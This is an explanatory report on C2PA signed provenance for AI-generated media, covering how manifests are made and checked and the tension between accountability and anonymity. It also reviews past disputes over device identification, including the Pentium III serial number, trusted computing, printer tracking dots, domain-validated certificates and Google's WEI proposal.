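# Accountability and anonymity in signed provenance for AI-generated media

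## How signed provenance records are made and checked

Signed provenance attaches a tamper-evident record to an image, video or sound file, so that someone who finds the file later can learn what made it and how it has changed since. "Provenance" here means only information about origin and alteration, so a record does not establish that what the file depicts is true. AI companies attach these records to the output of their generators, some cameras write them at capture, and some news publishers add them on release. The appeal is accountability, since a signed record ties a file to a party who can answer for it, but the same record could expose people who need to stay unnamed, such as a photographer under a hostile government or a source inside a company. The risk depends on what goes into the record and whose key signs it.

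Most current work follows one open standard, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Records made to that standard are publicly called Content Credentials. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. C2PA released a draft specification that September and announced the first full version in January 2022. The current version, 2.5, dates from 9 October 2026. The coalition is a project under the Linux Foundation. It has over 300 member organisations, institutions and individuals and a steering committee of 11, according to *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025).

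### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The cryptography is ordinary. Web browsers and signed PDF documents have relied on the same parts for decades.

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, the hash function that C2PA recommends by default, always gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. No published method finds two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so in practice the hash can stand in for the file, and a picture file that has the same hash as it did last week has not changed by a single bit.

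A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the picture and record the new hash. Digital signatures are used to prevent this. A signer holds two matched numbers, a secret signing key *sk* and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. The signer uses *sk* to compute a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) for a message *m*. Anyone with *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "yes" only if *s* came from the matching signing key and *m* has not changed. Verifying does not reveal *sk*, so anyone can check signatures that only the signer can make.

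A certificate is a short document that identifies a key's owner by pairing the public key with a name. A certificate authority (CA) signs it after checking the applicant. A higher authority may sign the CA's own certificate, and so on up to a root, forming a certificate chain. C2PA uses X.509, the same certificate format as the web, but keeps its own trust list, which is a published list of the authorities whose certificates a checking tool accepts as trusted. Whoever controls that list has a large say in which signers are accepted.

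### One image, from generator to reader

Suppose a user types a prompt into Tulip Image, a fictional AI image generator made by a fictional company, Tulip Labs. After generating the picture, the software writes a set of assertions, each a single statement about the file. C2PA defines 20 standard kinds of assertion and allows companies to add their own, but only two are compulsory, one of which is a list of actions. For a newly generated picture, C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* calls for the action "c2pa.created" with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", a code from the news industry's technical standards body for the output of a trained model.

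The other compulsory assertion is the hard binding, which ties the record to this exact file. The simplest version is a hash of the file's bytes, excluding those where the record will be stored, because a record cannot contain its own hash. For formats such as JPEG and PNG, which store their contents in labelled blocks, C2PA prefers a list of hashes covering the blocks.

The software then creates a claim that lists each assertion with its hash, and signs the claim with Tulip Labs' key. If someone changes an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they also change the claim to match, the signature is no longer valid. If they edit the image instead, the hard binding no longer matches it. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which the software embeds in the image file.

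A manifest backed only by the signer's certificate stops being valid when that certificate expires. To prevent this, the signer usually asks an outside time-stamp authority to confirm that the file and its manifest existed at a certain moment. A device with no internet connection can sign first and get the time-stamp later, as long as its certificate has not expired.

Stripped of its machine formatting, the result might look like the mock manifest below. The right-hand column marks what each field could identify.

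```
CLAIM
  generator            Tulip Image 3.2                    PRODUCT

ASSERTIONS
  c2pa.actions         c2pa.created                       -
                       trainedAlgorithmicMedia            -
  hard binding         SHA-256: 7d410c9e...               -
  ingredient           prompt: "my sister Ana             COULD NAME
   (inputTo)           at the lake"                       A PERSON
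  c2pa.metadata        place, time, device details        COULD POINT
                       (optional)                         TO A PERSON
  identity assertion   (optional, absent here)            COULD NAME


A PERSON
SIGNATURE
  certificate for      Tulip Labs Ltd                     COMPANY
  certificate from     Example Trust Services             COMPANY (CA)
  time-stamp from      Example Time Ltd                   COMPANY
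```

Now a magazine crops the picture in a C2PA-capable editing program. The program checks the file's existing manifest and starts a new one, which lists the earlier picture as an "ingredient" with the relation "parentOf" and includes the result of the check. The program also records that the picture was opened ("c2pa.opened") and cropped. It then hashes the cropped picture and signs the new claim, this time with a key belonging to the program's maker. The file contains both manifests, and the newer one is the active manifest.

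A later reader who has only the cropped version doesn't have the original pixels to compare with the first hard binding. The reader can still verify Tulip Labs' signature on the first claim, but has to trust that the editing program properly checked that the picture the magazine opened was Tulip's, and recorded the result accurately.

The reader's tool checks the record in roughly the reverse of the order in which it was made. According to version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), the tool locates the active manifest and its claim, then validates the signature, the time-stamp and the certificate's revocation status (an authority can withdraw a certificate early, for instance after a key leaks). It then checks the assertions and the ingredients, and finally hashes the picture to compare it with the hard binding. Along the way, it follows the certificate chain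 upwards to see whether it ends at an authority on the trust list. The trust list matters because anyone can create a certificate and sign a manifest with it. The signature will verify, and the tool should then report that the record is intact but the signer is not trusted.

### Whose name is on the signature

In the mock manifest, the user who typed the prompt has signed nothing and holds no key, which is normal. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate standards group, explains in *Identity Assertion* (2024) that the C2PA signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware produced the claim.

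An early version of C2PA's *Technical Specification* described letting creators and editors disclose "who created or changed an asset". According to Truepic, the January 2024 version, 2.0, redefined "creators" solely as hardware or software tools and left anything else to an extension mechanism. CAWG's identity assertion, approved in September 2024, now covers people and organisations. It is an optional statement through which they prove control of a digital identity and attach it to the file.

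So the core signature makes Tulip Labs answerable for generating the picture without identifying who asked for it. This partly protects the user's anonymity, but the prompt in the example contains a name, and someone with other records might be able to work out who took a photograph from the place or device details in its manifest.

### Finding a manifest that has gone missing

A manifest is metadata stored in the file beside the picture data, and social media platforms often drop it when they resize or recompress an upload. Even if the platform kept the manifest, the new bytes would no longer match the hard binding. Watermarks and fingerprints work on the content itself. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound, often carrying an identifier. A fingerprint is a compact description computed from the content and stored in a database so that software can recognise copies and near-copies.

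| | Signed metadata | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the file, beside the content, or in a separate file | Inside the pixels or sound | In a database or a manifest |
| What it holds | The whole manifest | Usually a short identifier | A description of the content |
| Changes the content? | No | Yes, ideally too little to notice | No |
| After resizing or recompression | Often lost, and the hard binding breaks | Often still readable | Often still matches |
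| Kind of match | Exact | Depends on reading the identifier | Usually approximate |

C2PA calls a watermark or fingerprint a soft binding when it is used to find a manifest. Tulip Labs could hide an identifier in the pixels before computing the hard binding, record the watermark in an assertion, and put a copy of the finished manifest in a repository, which is a searchable store of manifests. The repository need not hold the picture. If a reader later sees a shrunken copy of the picture on a platform that has discarded the metadata, the reader's tool can extract the identifier from the pixels, look it up in the repository and retrieve the manifest.

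This link is weaker than the one it replaces, because somebody might transfer the watermark from Tulip's picture to another, and the exact hash cannot be used to check a shrunken copy. C2PA therefore suggests also storing a fingerprint of the picture in the manifest. The tool computes a fingerprint of the picture it is checking and compares the two. A mismatch means that the picture has changed or was never the right one. If a file has neither manifest nor watermark, the fingerprint alone can serve as the search key. Fingerprint matching is usually approximate, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results before relying on them.

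C2PA does not require a central repository. Repository operators set their own privacy policies. Depending on the design, a lookup can send the operator the whole file or only the identifier, which affects how much the operator learns about what a reader is viewing.

Soft bindings also help when a manifest is present but misleading. In one of C2PA's worked scenarios, a citizen journalist films civil unrest, signs the video and deposits the manifest in a repository run by news organisations. Years later, someone removes that manifest, signs the video again and presents it as footage of a recent event. A suspicious news producer computes a soft binding, searches the repository and finds the original manifest with its earlier time-stamp. The forger's manifest may be technically valid, but the original shows that the footage is old. The search would have found nothing if the journalist had not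 deposited a copy.

### What a valid signature proves

If every check passes and the trust list covers the signer, the reader knows that neither the record nor the bytes it covers have changed since signing, and that the signature came from a key that a listed authority had certified for the named product or company. A time-stamp also shows that the file existed by a certain date. This is useful, especially for AI output. If Tulip Labs signs a statement that its model generated a picture, it will find that statement hard to disown later unless it argues that somebody stole or misused its key.

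A valid provenance record doesn't show that its assertions are true, and C2PA says explicitly that Content Credentials make no judgement on this. If a signing camera photographs a screen displaying an AI-generated picture, it will produce a valid record of a genuine photograph. Careful publishers can also attach credentials to inaccurate material. In March 2024 the BBC attached Content Credentials to a news video about gang violence in Haiti, and outside analysts then showed that the gunfire on the soundtrack came from another recording. The BBC issued a correction and muted the passage. The credentials could show that the video came from the BBC, but not whether its soundtrack was authentic.

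A valid record can also be incomplete. A program that ignores C2PA may alter a file without updating its manifest, and a later program may then sign the altered version. C2PA allows this on the grounds that people can still trust the file based on who signed it last. That is reasonable when the signer is a newsroom with a reputation to lose, but less so when it is software that signs any file its user opens.

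In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz, Sherman and colleagues call C2PA promising but warn that it may mislead users, platforms and policymakers who rely on it too early. They advise against using it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. C2PA itself says the standard is not a cure-all for misinformation and presents it as a complement to fact-checking and forensic analysis. The two groups largely agree that a signature has a limited meaning, but they disagree about whether the current specifications are sound enough to support even that meaning when the stakes are high.

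A missing manifest proves almost nothing. The file may predate the standard or come from a tool that does not sign, or a platform may have stripped the record on upload. As long as unsigned files remain this common, someone who publishes one does not stand out.

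## What accountability and anonymity mean for a media file

Accountability for AI-generated media can mean that viewers know a file came from an AI model, that the company behind the model answers for it, or that someone can find the person who made or spread it. One signed record can help with all three, which makes them easy to confuse, but only the third requires a person's identity.

### Three kinds of accountability

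Suppose someone uses Tulip Image, the fictional generator, to make a picture of a mayor taking a bribe, and the picture spreads just before an election.

To warn viewers, the record only needs to include the fact that a model generated the picture. The list of actions that C2PA requires already covers this, and a trusted company's signature gives viewers a reason to believe it, so the user's name would add nothing to the warning.

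Holding Tulip Labs responsible requires the company's name and, preferably, the product version. A journalist or regulator can then ask why the generator produced an image of a real mayor committing a crime, and whether Tulip labels its output as reliably as it promised. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights organisation WITNESS, called for this sort of accountability in his testimony to US senators, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He proposed firm responsibility across the whole chain of companies that build and deploy AI, standard disclosure for AI-made content, opt-in provenance for everything else, and a ban on including personal data by default. Campaigners can therefore demand a lot of AI companies without asking for users' names.

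Finding the person who made the picture is harder. An investigator has to trace the file to an account, device or key, and then to a person. The ordinary C2PA signature doesn't identify that person because it belongs to a product. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that provenance frameworks address whether the claimed tool produced an image, but not who is responsible for harmful use of it. Tulip Labs could keep logs that connect each picture to a user account, but the paper points out that such logs raise privacy concerns, depend on cooperation from companies in different countries, and fail when someone runs an open-source model on their own computer.

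Identifying an account also doesn't identify the person behind it. The investigator may need data from an email company and an internet provider, and Columbia University's *Freedom of Speech*, a set of lecture slides, explains that many holders of such data will not release it unless compelled. Sometimes the law forbids them to release it voluntarily. Compelling release generally requires a legal claim, such as libel or threats. The person who made the mayor's picture may not be the one who spread it, in which case the platform's upload records matter more than anything in the manifest.

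Putting the user's name in the manifest would shorten this search, but it would also reveal the name to everyone who receives the file. A company can keep its log private until someone shows good cause to see it.

### Anonymous to whom?

The standard definitions come from Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*. A person is anonymous if an attacker cannot sufficiently identify them within a group of possible people, called the anonymity set. "Attacker" is a neutral term that covers a court with a warrant as well as a stalker. Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues (2013), in *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, also define anonymity from the viewpoint of a particular observer, so "this photographer is anonymous" is incomplete without a specified observer. Four observers matter most for signed media.

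| Observer | What it can usually see | What it may be able to connect |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The file and its manifest | Files signed with the same certificate |
| A platform | The same, plus the uploader's account, network address and upload time | A file and an account, even if the file has no manifest |
| The certificate issuer | The published file, plus its own records of who or what received each certificate | A signature and a customer or device |
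| A state with legal powers | Its own records, plus whatever it can make the others hand over | Any of the above, in combination |

Pseudonymity means acting under a stable label other than one's real name. The label lets others connect a person's works and lets the person build a reputation. Pfitzmann and Hansen stress that the word describes only the use of a label, not how hard it is to find the holder. A bank account number is a pseudonym to most people, but the bank can look up the customer.

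Signatures are unlinkable if an observer cannot tell whether two of them came from the same signer. A signer can be anonymous even if their signatures are linkable. For example, an observer could know that one person took 40 pictures without knowing who that person is.

Traceable anonymity hides the signer's identity from the public but lets a designated party reveal it. Pfitzmann and Hansen call such a party an identity broker. The broker checks the person's legal identity, vouches for their pseudonym, and agrees to disclose the identity only under defined circumstances. This makes accountability possible "in spite of anonymity", but the signer is never anonymous to the broker or to anyone who can force the broker to disclose the identity.

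### Unlinkability as a guessing game

Cryptographers often define a privacy property as a game that an observer should not be able to win. In the game for unlinkability, two photographers, Mara and Ben, both hold valid signing keys. A referee secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Mara signs two pictures, and if it lands tails, Mara signs one and Ben signs the other. The observer receives the signed pictures, may consult any records it normally holds, and guesses whether there was one signer or two.

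Blind guessing is right half the time, so the useful measure is how far the observer can get from that:

advantage = | P(correct guess) − 1/2 |

The signatures are unlinkable to this observer if no practical strategy gives an advantage noticeably above zero. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a guide to security properties for two programs that analyse cryptographic protocols, expresses the same idea as P(s)|P(s) ≈ P(s)|P(t), which means that user *s* acting twice looks the same as users *s* and *t* acting once each.

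If Mara uses one certificate for every picture, anyone can tell that two pictures are from the same signer by checking whether the certificates match. If she gets a new certificate for each picture, the public sees two unrelated certificates and can only guess, but the issuer can look up both in its records and identify her every time. Christian Paquin, who has built prototypes of more private signing for C2PA, stresses this gap between issuers and everyone else in *Privacy for C2PA signers*. Later sections cover methods intended to close it.

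The game tests only the signature, so the referee must choose pictures that don't reveal the photographer in some other way, such as through a reflection in a window. Outside the game, no referee screens out pictures that identify the photographer.

### Counting the possible signers

One measure of anonymity is the number of people who could have signed. If all *N* of them are equally likely to have signed, the observer's uncertainty is log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the group in half.

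Suppose a news agency has 500 photographers, and a signature proves only that one of them took a certain picture. The uncertainty about who took it is log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. But the manifest also gives a time and place, and the country's border records show that only four of the agency's photographers could have been there. The uncertainty falls to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The time and place reveal about 7 of the 9 bits, although the signature is as private as before. A government willing to detain all four photographers doesn't need to know which of them took the picture.

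The possible signers are rarely equally likely. If person *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the general formula is Shannon's entropy:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest using entropy to measure the anonymity a system gives its users as a whole, but warn that entropy can be high even when there are a few "likely suspects". Suppose the police think there is a 50% chance that one particular photographer took a picture, and divide the remaining 50% equally among 499 others. The entropy is still about 5.5 bits, the same as for 45 equally likely people. For someone at risk, the probability the police assign to them matters more than the entropy of the group.

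Photographers are easier to identify when an observer can link their pictures. Suppose a second picture, taken in another town a week later, fits six photographers, only one of whom also fits the first picture. An observer who knows that the same person took both can identify the photographer. If the signatures are unlinkable, the observer has two separate lists and no reason to compare them. An observer who keeps records of linked pictures can go on narrowing the list for years, and hiring more photographers later won't help, because they could not have taken the old pictures.

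### Four people with different claims

Three of the following cases come from Paquin; the fourth, a sexual deepfake of a classmate, pulls the other way.

The first case is a photographer who documents human rights abuses under a hostile government and wants to show an affiliation with a news agency. In Paquin's version, even the agency does not want to be able to identify the photographer, in case somebody compels it to do so. The photographer must therefore be anonymous among the agency's staff to every observer in the table. Viewers can fairly ask for proof that a current member of a vetted group signed the picture, and for the agency to stand behind it, but not for the photographer's name. However, if one of its photographers signs a staged picture, the agency must answer for the picture without being able to tell from the signature whom to dismiss.

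A confidential source who is willing to be known to a journalist may send the newsroom a signed video. The newsroom wants to publish it with its authenticity intact but without the source's name or any device identifier. Viewers can fairly ask the newsroom to confirm that it checked the original signature and to describe what it removed, and the source can ask that nothing in the published file lead back to them. Paquin also describes a harder variant in which a whistleblower signs recordings with an identity issued by their employer, so the certificate issuer is the party they fear. Even perfect cryptography offers limited protection here, because if only five people were in the room, the employer starts with at most 2.3 bits of uncertainty about who made the recording.

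Paquin's Banksy-style artist wants people to link the works, so the artist signs everything with one key and withholds their legal name. The public can fairly expect the key to stay the same, which is enough to expose an imitator. A buyer who pays in advance might reasonably want more, such as an arrangement Pfitzmann and Hansen mention in which the holder of a pseudonym sets money aside to cover claims against it. The artist's main risk is that one slip would attach a name to the whole body of work, because the same key links all of it.

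The last person makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate and passes it around a school. The victim can fairly demand that platforms remove the picture, that anyone who sees it can learn that it is fake, and that the company behind the tool explain why the tool produced it. None of this requires the maker's name, but stopping the maker or getting redress from them usually does. The maker has no good claim to stay anonymous to a school or court dealing with the harm, although anyone under suspicion can fairly demand a process that checks the evidence, since several people may share an account. Signed provenance will help only if the maker used a tool that signs its output and keeps logs. In a school, asking who had the original photograph may work faster.

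Traceable anonymity is a reasonable answer to the deepfake taken alone. But if the classmate and the photographer use the same system, anyone who can trace the classmate can also trace the photographer, and a hostile government can issue a legal order to have that done. The two could instead use different systems, with an AI generator keeping account logs and a camera keeping none. This fits Gregory's proposal to treat AI-made content and other media differently. The split is imperfect because dissidents also use AI tools, for example to disguise a witness's face, but it is still better than a single rule for every file.

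### The case for naming people

The most pressing argument for names is that they can help victims. The legal scholar Danielle Citron has urged website operators to design for more civil behaviour among users. *Cyber-Exploitation and Distributed Enforcement* (2015), a response to that work, adds that sites built to make users accountable also help harassment victims who decide to go to court. A victim who cannot identify anyone may have nobody to sue. This supports keeping some way to identify the person responsible, but it doesn't require making that person's name public.

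Creators have their own reasons to want names attached. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials, argues in *Event Recap* that audiences are often unsure whether a file came from its supposed author. To restore trust online, it says, creators must be able to state verifiably who they are, and audiences must be able to evaluate the claim. A photographer whose work circulates without credit would presumably agree. But this argument supports letting people sign their names, and it still holds if others choose not to.

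Deterrence would be the justification for making names compulsory. Justice Antonin Scalia argued this forcefully in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some of them unsigned. Ohio law required political literature to carry the issuer's name and address, and the state elections commission fined her $100, according to the Federal Election Commission's *McIntyre v. Ohio*.

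In his dissent, Scalia argued that a person who must sign a document is much less likely to lie in it. A signing rule is also easier to enforce than a ban on falsehood, because officials can see at once that a leaflet has no name on it but need longer to prove it false. He thought that signatures would discourage nasty but legal smears, and noted that 49 states had similar laws. He concluded that anonymity "facilitates wrong by eliminating accountability", but accepted an exception for people who face threats, harassment or reprisals.

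The evidence from online abuse is weaker than Scalia's confidence suggests. *Report into the Connection between Abuse and Anonymity*, which the research agency Revealing Reality produced for the British government, found only limited evidence in previous work that restricting anonymity would reduce abuse overall, partly because other kinds of abuse might increase. *How Can Online Anonymity Affect Hate*, from the American anti-hate organisation ADL, records that Google introduced a real-name policy in 2011 and dropped it in 2014 after widespread criticism. The question-and-answer site Quora reversed its own policy in 2021. Names may still deter some people, and lying about a candidate may differ from insulting a stranger, but this evidence is a weak basis for a rule that would cover everybody.

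### The case for anonymous speech

McIntyre won. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that "Anonymity is a shield from the tyranny of the majority", and that it protects unpopular people from retaliation and their ideas from suppression. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that people abuse anonymity, but held that Ohio could punish fraud and libel directly and already had laws for doing so, whereas the signing rule also covered leaflets that nobody had accused of being false. A determined liar could also use a false name. The majority thought that adding the name of a private citizen unknown to the reader would do little to inform voters.

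That last point applies well to media files. Most viewers learn almost nothing from "Jane Smith took this" but a good deal from "a Reuters photographer took this", and the photographer can disclose the affiliation without the danger of giving a name. The decision's legal force is narrower, since it restrains American governments, not a software company choosing its default settings, and the majority left room for more limited identification requirements. A later section covers how current labelling laws deal with names.

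Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result for historical reasons, and his opinion describes an early dispute over traceable anonymity. In 1787 Benjamin Russell, a Boston newspaper editor, refused to print attacks on the proposed US Constitution unless the writers left their names with him, to be "handed to the publick, if required". Opponents of the Constitution called this an assault on the freedom of the press, and Russell backed down. Thomas also recalls the New York printer John Peter Zenger, who refused to say who had written attacks on the colonial governor, so the governor prosecuted him instead. Anyone who holds a list of names can be pressured to reveal it, which is why Paquin's news agency would rather not have one.

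Human rights groups defend anonymity by pointing to present-day dangers. In 2022 WITNESS welcomed C2PA's decision to permit anonymous and pseudonymous signing in its first version, but warned that companies could still build tools that demanded personal identifiers. WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA* describes an activist who accidentally leaves a location in a file and becomes a target, and a country that legally requires journalists to identify themselves through the system. C2PA acknowledges in its own harms assessment that its privacy features cannot rule out state surveillance, including through legislation. These are mostly warnings about possible harms, though WITNESS also cites real cases in which leaked metadata exposed people. WITNESS has helped develop provenance tools, so its concerns are unlikely to reflect opposition to the technology itself.

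Some defenders of anonymity argue that it has value even for people who are not in danger. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explores the value of anonymity beyond the risk of suppressed speech. It disputes Mark Zuckerberg's remark that having two identities shows "a lack of integrity". People commonly show different sides of themselves to their family, their employer and their friends, and a real-name rule can make it hard to keep those audiences separate. A teacher who draws satirical cartoons at weekends may face no threat but still prefer that pupils not find the cartoons.

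Scalia and the majority both allowed exceptions, so they differ mostly on the default. Under Scalia's rule, people sign unless they can show they are in danger. That may work tolerably well for a party with a documented history of harassment, but it works badly for a frightened source, who would have to identify themselves to an official to be allowed to stay anonymous.

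## Earlier disputes over identifying and attesting devices

Technology companies and their customers argued about identification by default long before anyone signed images. The six disputes below range from one over a serial number in a 1999 processor to one over an identity check for app developers that Google will extend worldwide from January 2027. Their outcomes differed widely, and the quality of the cryptography explains little of the difference.

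### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III, its next processor, would contain a unique 96-bit serial number that software could read. Intel expected companies to use the number to keep track of their computers, and online shops to use it as an extra check at login. If someone typed the right password on a computer with an unfamiliar serial number, the shop could ask more questions.

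Within a week, privacy groups including the Electronic Privacy Information Center called for a boycott. They feared that many websites would ask for the number and use it to link a person's visits across sites. Unlike a cookie, the number was built into the chip and could not be deleted. Intel then promised to ship the chip with the number switched off by default and to supply a program for controlling it. Shortly before the processor went on sale, the German computer magazine *c't* reported that other software could switch the number back on without the owner's knowledge.

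The number was also an unreliable way to identify a computer. It wasn't a signing key, so a website had to rely on a program on the user's computer to read the number and report it correctly. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier pointed out that someone could alter the program to report any number. A fraudster could therefore use someone else's number, while honest users sent their real one everywhere. In April 2000 Intel said it would leave the feature out of its next generation of processors.

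### Trusted computing and the "privacy CA"

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in 1999. The alliance designed the Trusted Platform Module, a chip with a secret key that supports attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a device or program is genuine and in an approved state.

As the computer starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. The chip combines that hash with the value already in one of its registers (‖ means "joined to"):

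new value = SHA-1(old value ‖ hash of the next program)

Software cannot set the register to a value of its choice, so a program that has already run cannot erase the record of itself. To check the device, a remote server sends a random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value, and the server compares the value with those it accepts.

In June 2002 the public learned of Palladium, Microsoft's plan to use this kind of hardware in Windows. Palladium would have let programs run in an area of memory sealed off from other software on the machine, including software the owner had chosen to install.

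Each TCPA chip had a permanent "endorsement key", and the alliance expected the chip's manufacturer to issue a certificate for it. If a computer showed that certificate to every website, the sites could use it to track the computer, as they could with the Pentium III's serial number, but nobody could fake the endorsement key. TCPA therefore added an intermediary called a privacy CA. The computer shows the privacy CA its permanent certificate and a new short-term key, and the privacy CA certifies the short-term key, which is the only one websites see.

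The privacy CA sees both keys, so it can link all of a machine's short-term keys to each other. In *Cryptographic privacy protection in TCPA*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, the pseudonymous AARG!Anonymous (2002) noted that the privacy CA could also certify machines that did not exist. AARG!Anonymous ranked the design among the worst available options because it gave the weakest privacy and let a privacy CA undermine the whole system's security.

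The power to identify machines did help against owners who cheated with a secret key extracted from a chip. If an owner publishes such a key, anyone can pretend to have a genuine chip, but the operators can see the key and revoke it. If the owner keeps it private, the only clue is suspicious behaviour under some short-term key, and somebody has to connect that key to the permanent one. A privacy CA can do this only if it has seen both.

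More private credentials could make revocation harder to check. In a reply with the same title, Adam Back (2002) worked out that with one promising type, a website would have to test each visitor's credential against every revoked one, so 10,000 revocations would mean 10,000 tests per visit. The alliance's successor, the Trusted Computing Group, later adopted direct anonymous attestation, a signing method that needs no privacy CA. A later section explains its mathematics.

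Some critics were mainly concerned about control, which better anonymity would not have addressed. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, warned that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to software companies, which could, for example, make documents that opened only in their own programs. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing".

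In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override. An owner physically present at the machine could tell the chip to attest to software of the owner's choosing, regardless of what was actually running. Attestation would still reveal tampering by malware, which could not trigger the override because it required physical presence. But a bank or film studio could no longer use attestation to dictate which software the owner ran. The Trusted Computing Group never adopted the idea, probably because attestation that viewers could falsify would be of no use to a film studio.

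Microsoft renamed Palladium in 2003 and had put most of the plan aside by 2004. Windows Vista kept little of it beyond disk encryption. The chip began as an optional part that many owners never switched on, but Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires one.

### Tracking dots in colour laser printers

Many colour laser printers and copiers cover each page with a repeating pattern of yellow tracking dots, which are almost invisible without magnification or blue light. Printer companies never asked the public about these dots. A Xerox scientist told *PC World* in 2004 that the company had developed the technique about 20 years earlier to calm fears that people would use colour copiers to counterfeit money.

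In 2005 EFF decoded the tracking dots printed by one line of Xerox printers. The dots formed a grid of 15 columns by 8 rows that encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. EFF objected that no US law stopped the Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, from using the dots to trace other documents. Government papers that EFF later obtained suggested that all the major manufacturers had secretly agreed with governments to make their printers' output traceable. In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden published software that hides the pattern by adding extra dots. The manufacturers have not withdrawn the technique and generally offer no setting to turn it off.

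The dots identify a machine, so an investigator still needs sales records or an office's print logs to identify a person. This matters in the case of Reality Winner, because many accounts say the dots gave her away. In May 2017 Winner, an American intelligence contractor, printed a classified report on Russian interference in the US election and mailed it to the news site The Intercept.

The Intercept published a scan of the document on 5 June 2017, and the security researcher Rob Graham decoded its printer tracking dots, which encoded a serial number and a printing time on 9 May. But the FBI had arrested Reality Winner two days before publication, so the published scan cannot have led to her arrest.

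A reporter had already shown a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. An FBI agent stated in an affidavit that the pages looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report, and one of them, Winner, had exchanged emails with the news site from her work computer. The affidavit doesn't mention dots. Investigators may have read the dots on the reporter's copy, but nobody has publicly established that they did, and they would not have needed to. The print log alone cut the uncertainty to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and the emails removed most of the rest.

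### Web certificates without legal names

Web certificates moved in the opposite direction, from checking applicants' legal names to not checking them. A certificate lets a browser set up an encrypted connection to a website and confirm that it has reached the right domain, such as example.com. In the 1990s a certificate authority typically also checked the applicant's legal identity, using company documents and phone calls. Certificates often cost hundreds of dollars a year, and most sites did not have one.

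In the early 2000s some certificate authorities began selling a cheaper kind of certificate based on domain validation. The applicant proves control of the domain, for example by placing a random value chosen by the authority at a certain address on the site. Software can check this in seconds without identifying the applicant. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in December 2015, automated the whole process and made it free. It reported, using data from the Firefox browser, that the encrypted share of page loads rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020.

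Some commercial certificate authorities and security companies correctly objected that fraudsters would get certificates too. The SSL Store, a certificate seller, counted about 15,000 Let's Encrypt certificates issued by March 2017 for domain names containing "PayPal", and judged that nearly all belonged to phishing sites. Let's Encrypt replied that certificate authorities are not in a good position to police what websites publish.

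Names turned out to be weak protection anyway. In 2007 the industry introduced "extended validation" certificates, which made browsers show a company's legal name in the address bar. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a certificate in that name, which looked just like the well-known payments company's. Chrome and Firefox removed the names from the address bar in 2019, after research suggested that users rarely noticed them.

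It's hard to say how much of the spread of encryption came from dropping identity checks. Price and automation mattered, and so did pressure from browsers, since Chrome labelled every unencrypted site "Not secure" from July 2018. But an authority that had to read company documents could hardly have issued certificates free and within seconds. Dropping the checks also meant that Chrome's warning didn't force site owners to identify themselves, because the owner of an anonymous blog could remove it without giving Let's Encrypt a name. The domain works as a pseudonym, although the registrar may well know the customer.

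### Google's Web Environment Integrity

In April 2023 four Google engineers proposed bringing attestation to web browsers (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023, *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*). They wanted to help websites detect fake engagement, advertising fraud, game cheats and mass account creation. Websites were already looking for these by collecting enough detail about each visitor's device to recognise it again, a practice called device fingerprinting. The engineers hoped that one coarse, signed verdict could replace that detail.

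Under the proposal, known as WEI, a web page would request a judgment of the device from an attester, usually the maker of the operating system. The attester would return a signed token containing its own name, its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy, and a value tied to that request, so that nobody could steal the token and use it for another. The website's server would check the signature and decide what to do. Wiser and colleagues ruled out any unique device identifier but left open whether the token should name the browser.

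WEI's design was fairly careful on linkability, and the objections were mostly about power. EFF's *WEI?* warned that some websites would probably block everyone without an "approved" operating system and browser, and that it would be harder for new browsers to get started. In the discussion under *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023), a notice to Chrome's developers, one user asked what would stop sites from blocking people who switched attestation off, since many banking apps already refused to run on phones that failed a similar Google check. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, told his former colleagues to retract the proposal.

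Wiser and colleagues had anticipated this and suggested a "holdback". For a small percentage of device-website pairs, a device that could attest would behave for a long period as if it could not. A website that turned away every visitor without a token would then lose some legitimate customers. The engineers hoped that sites would instead use attestation for statistics, or to let some visitors skip a puzzle. A Google engineer later mentioned 5% or 10% as possible sizes for the holdback, in a comment reposted as *Google employee responds to all the negative feedback WEI*.

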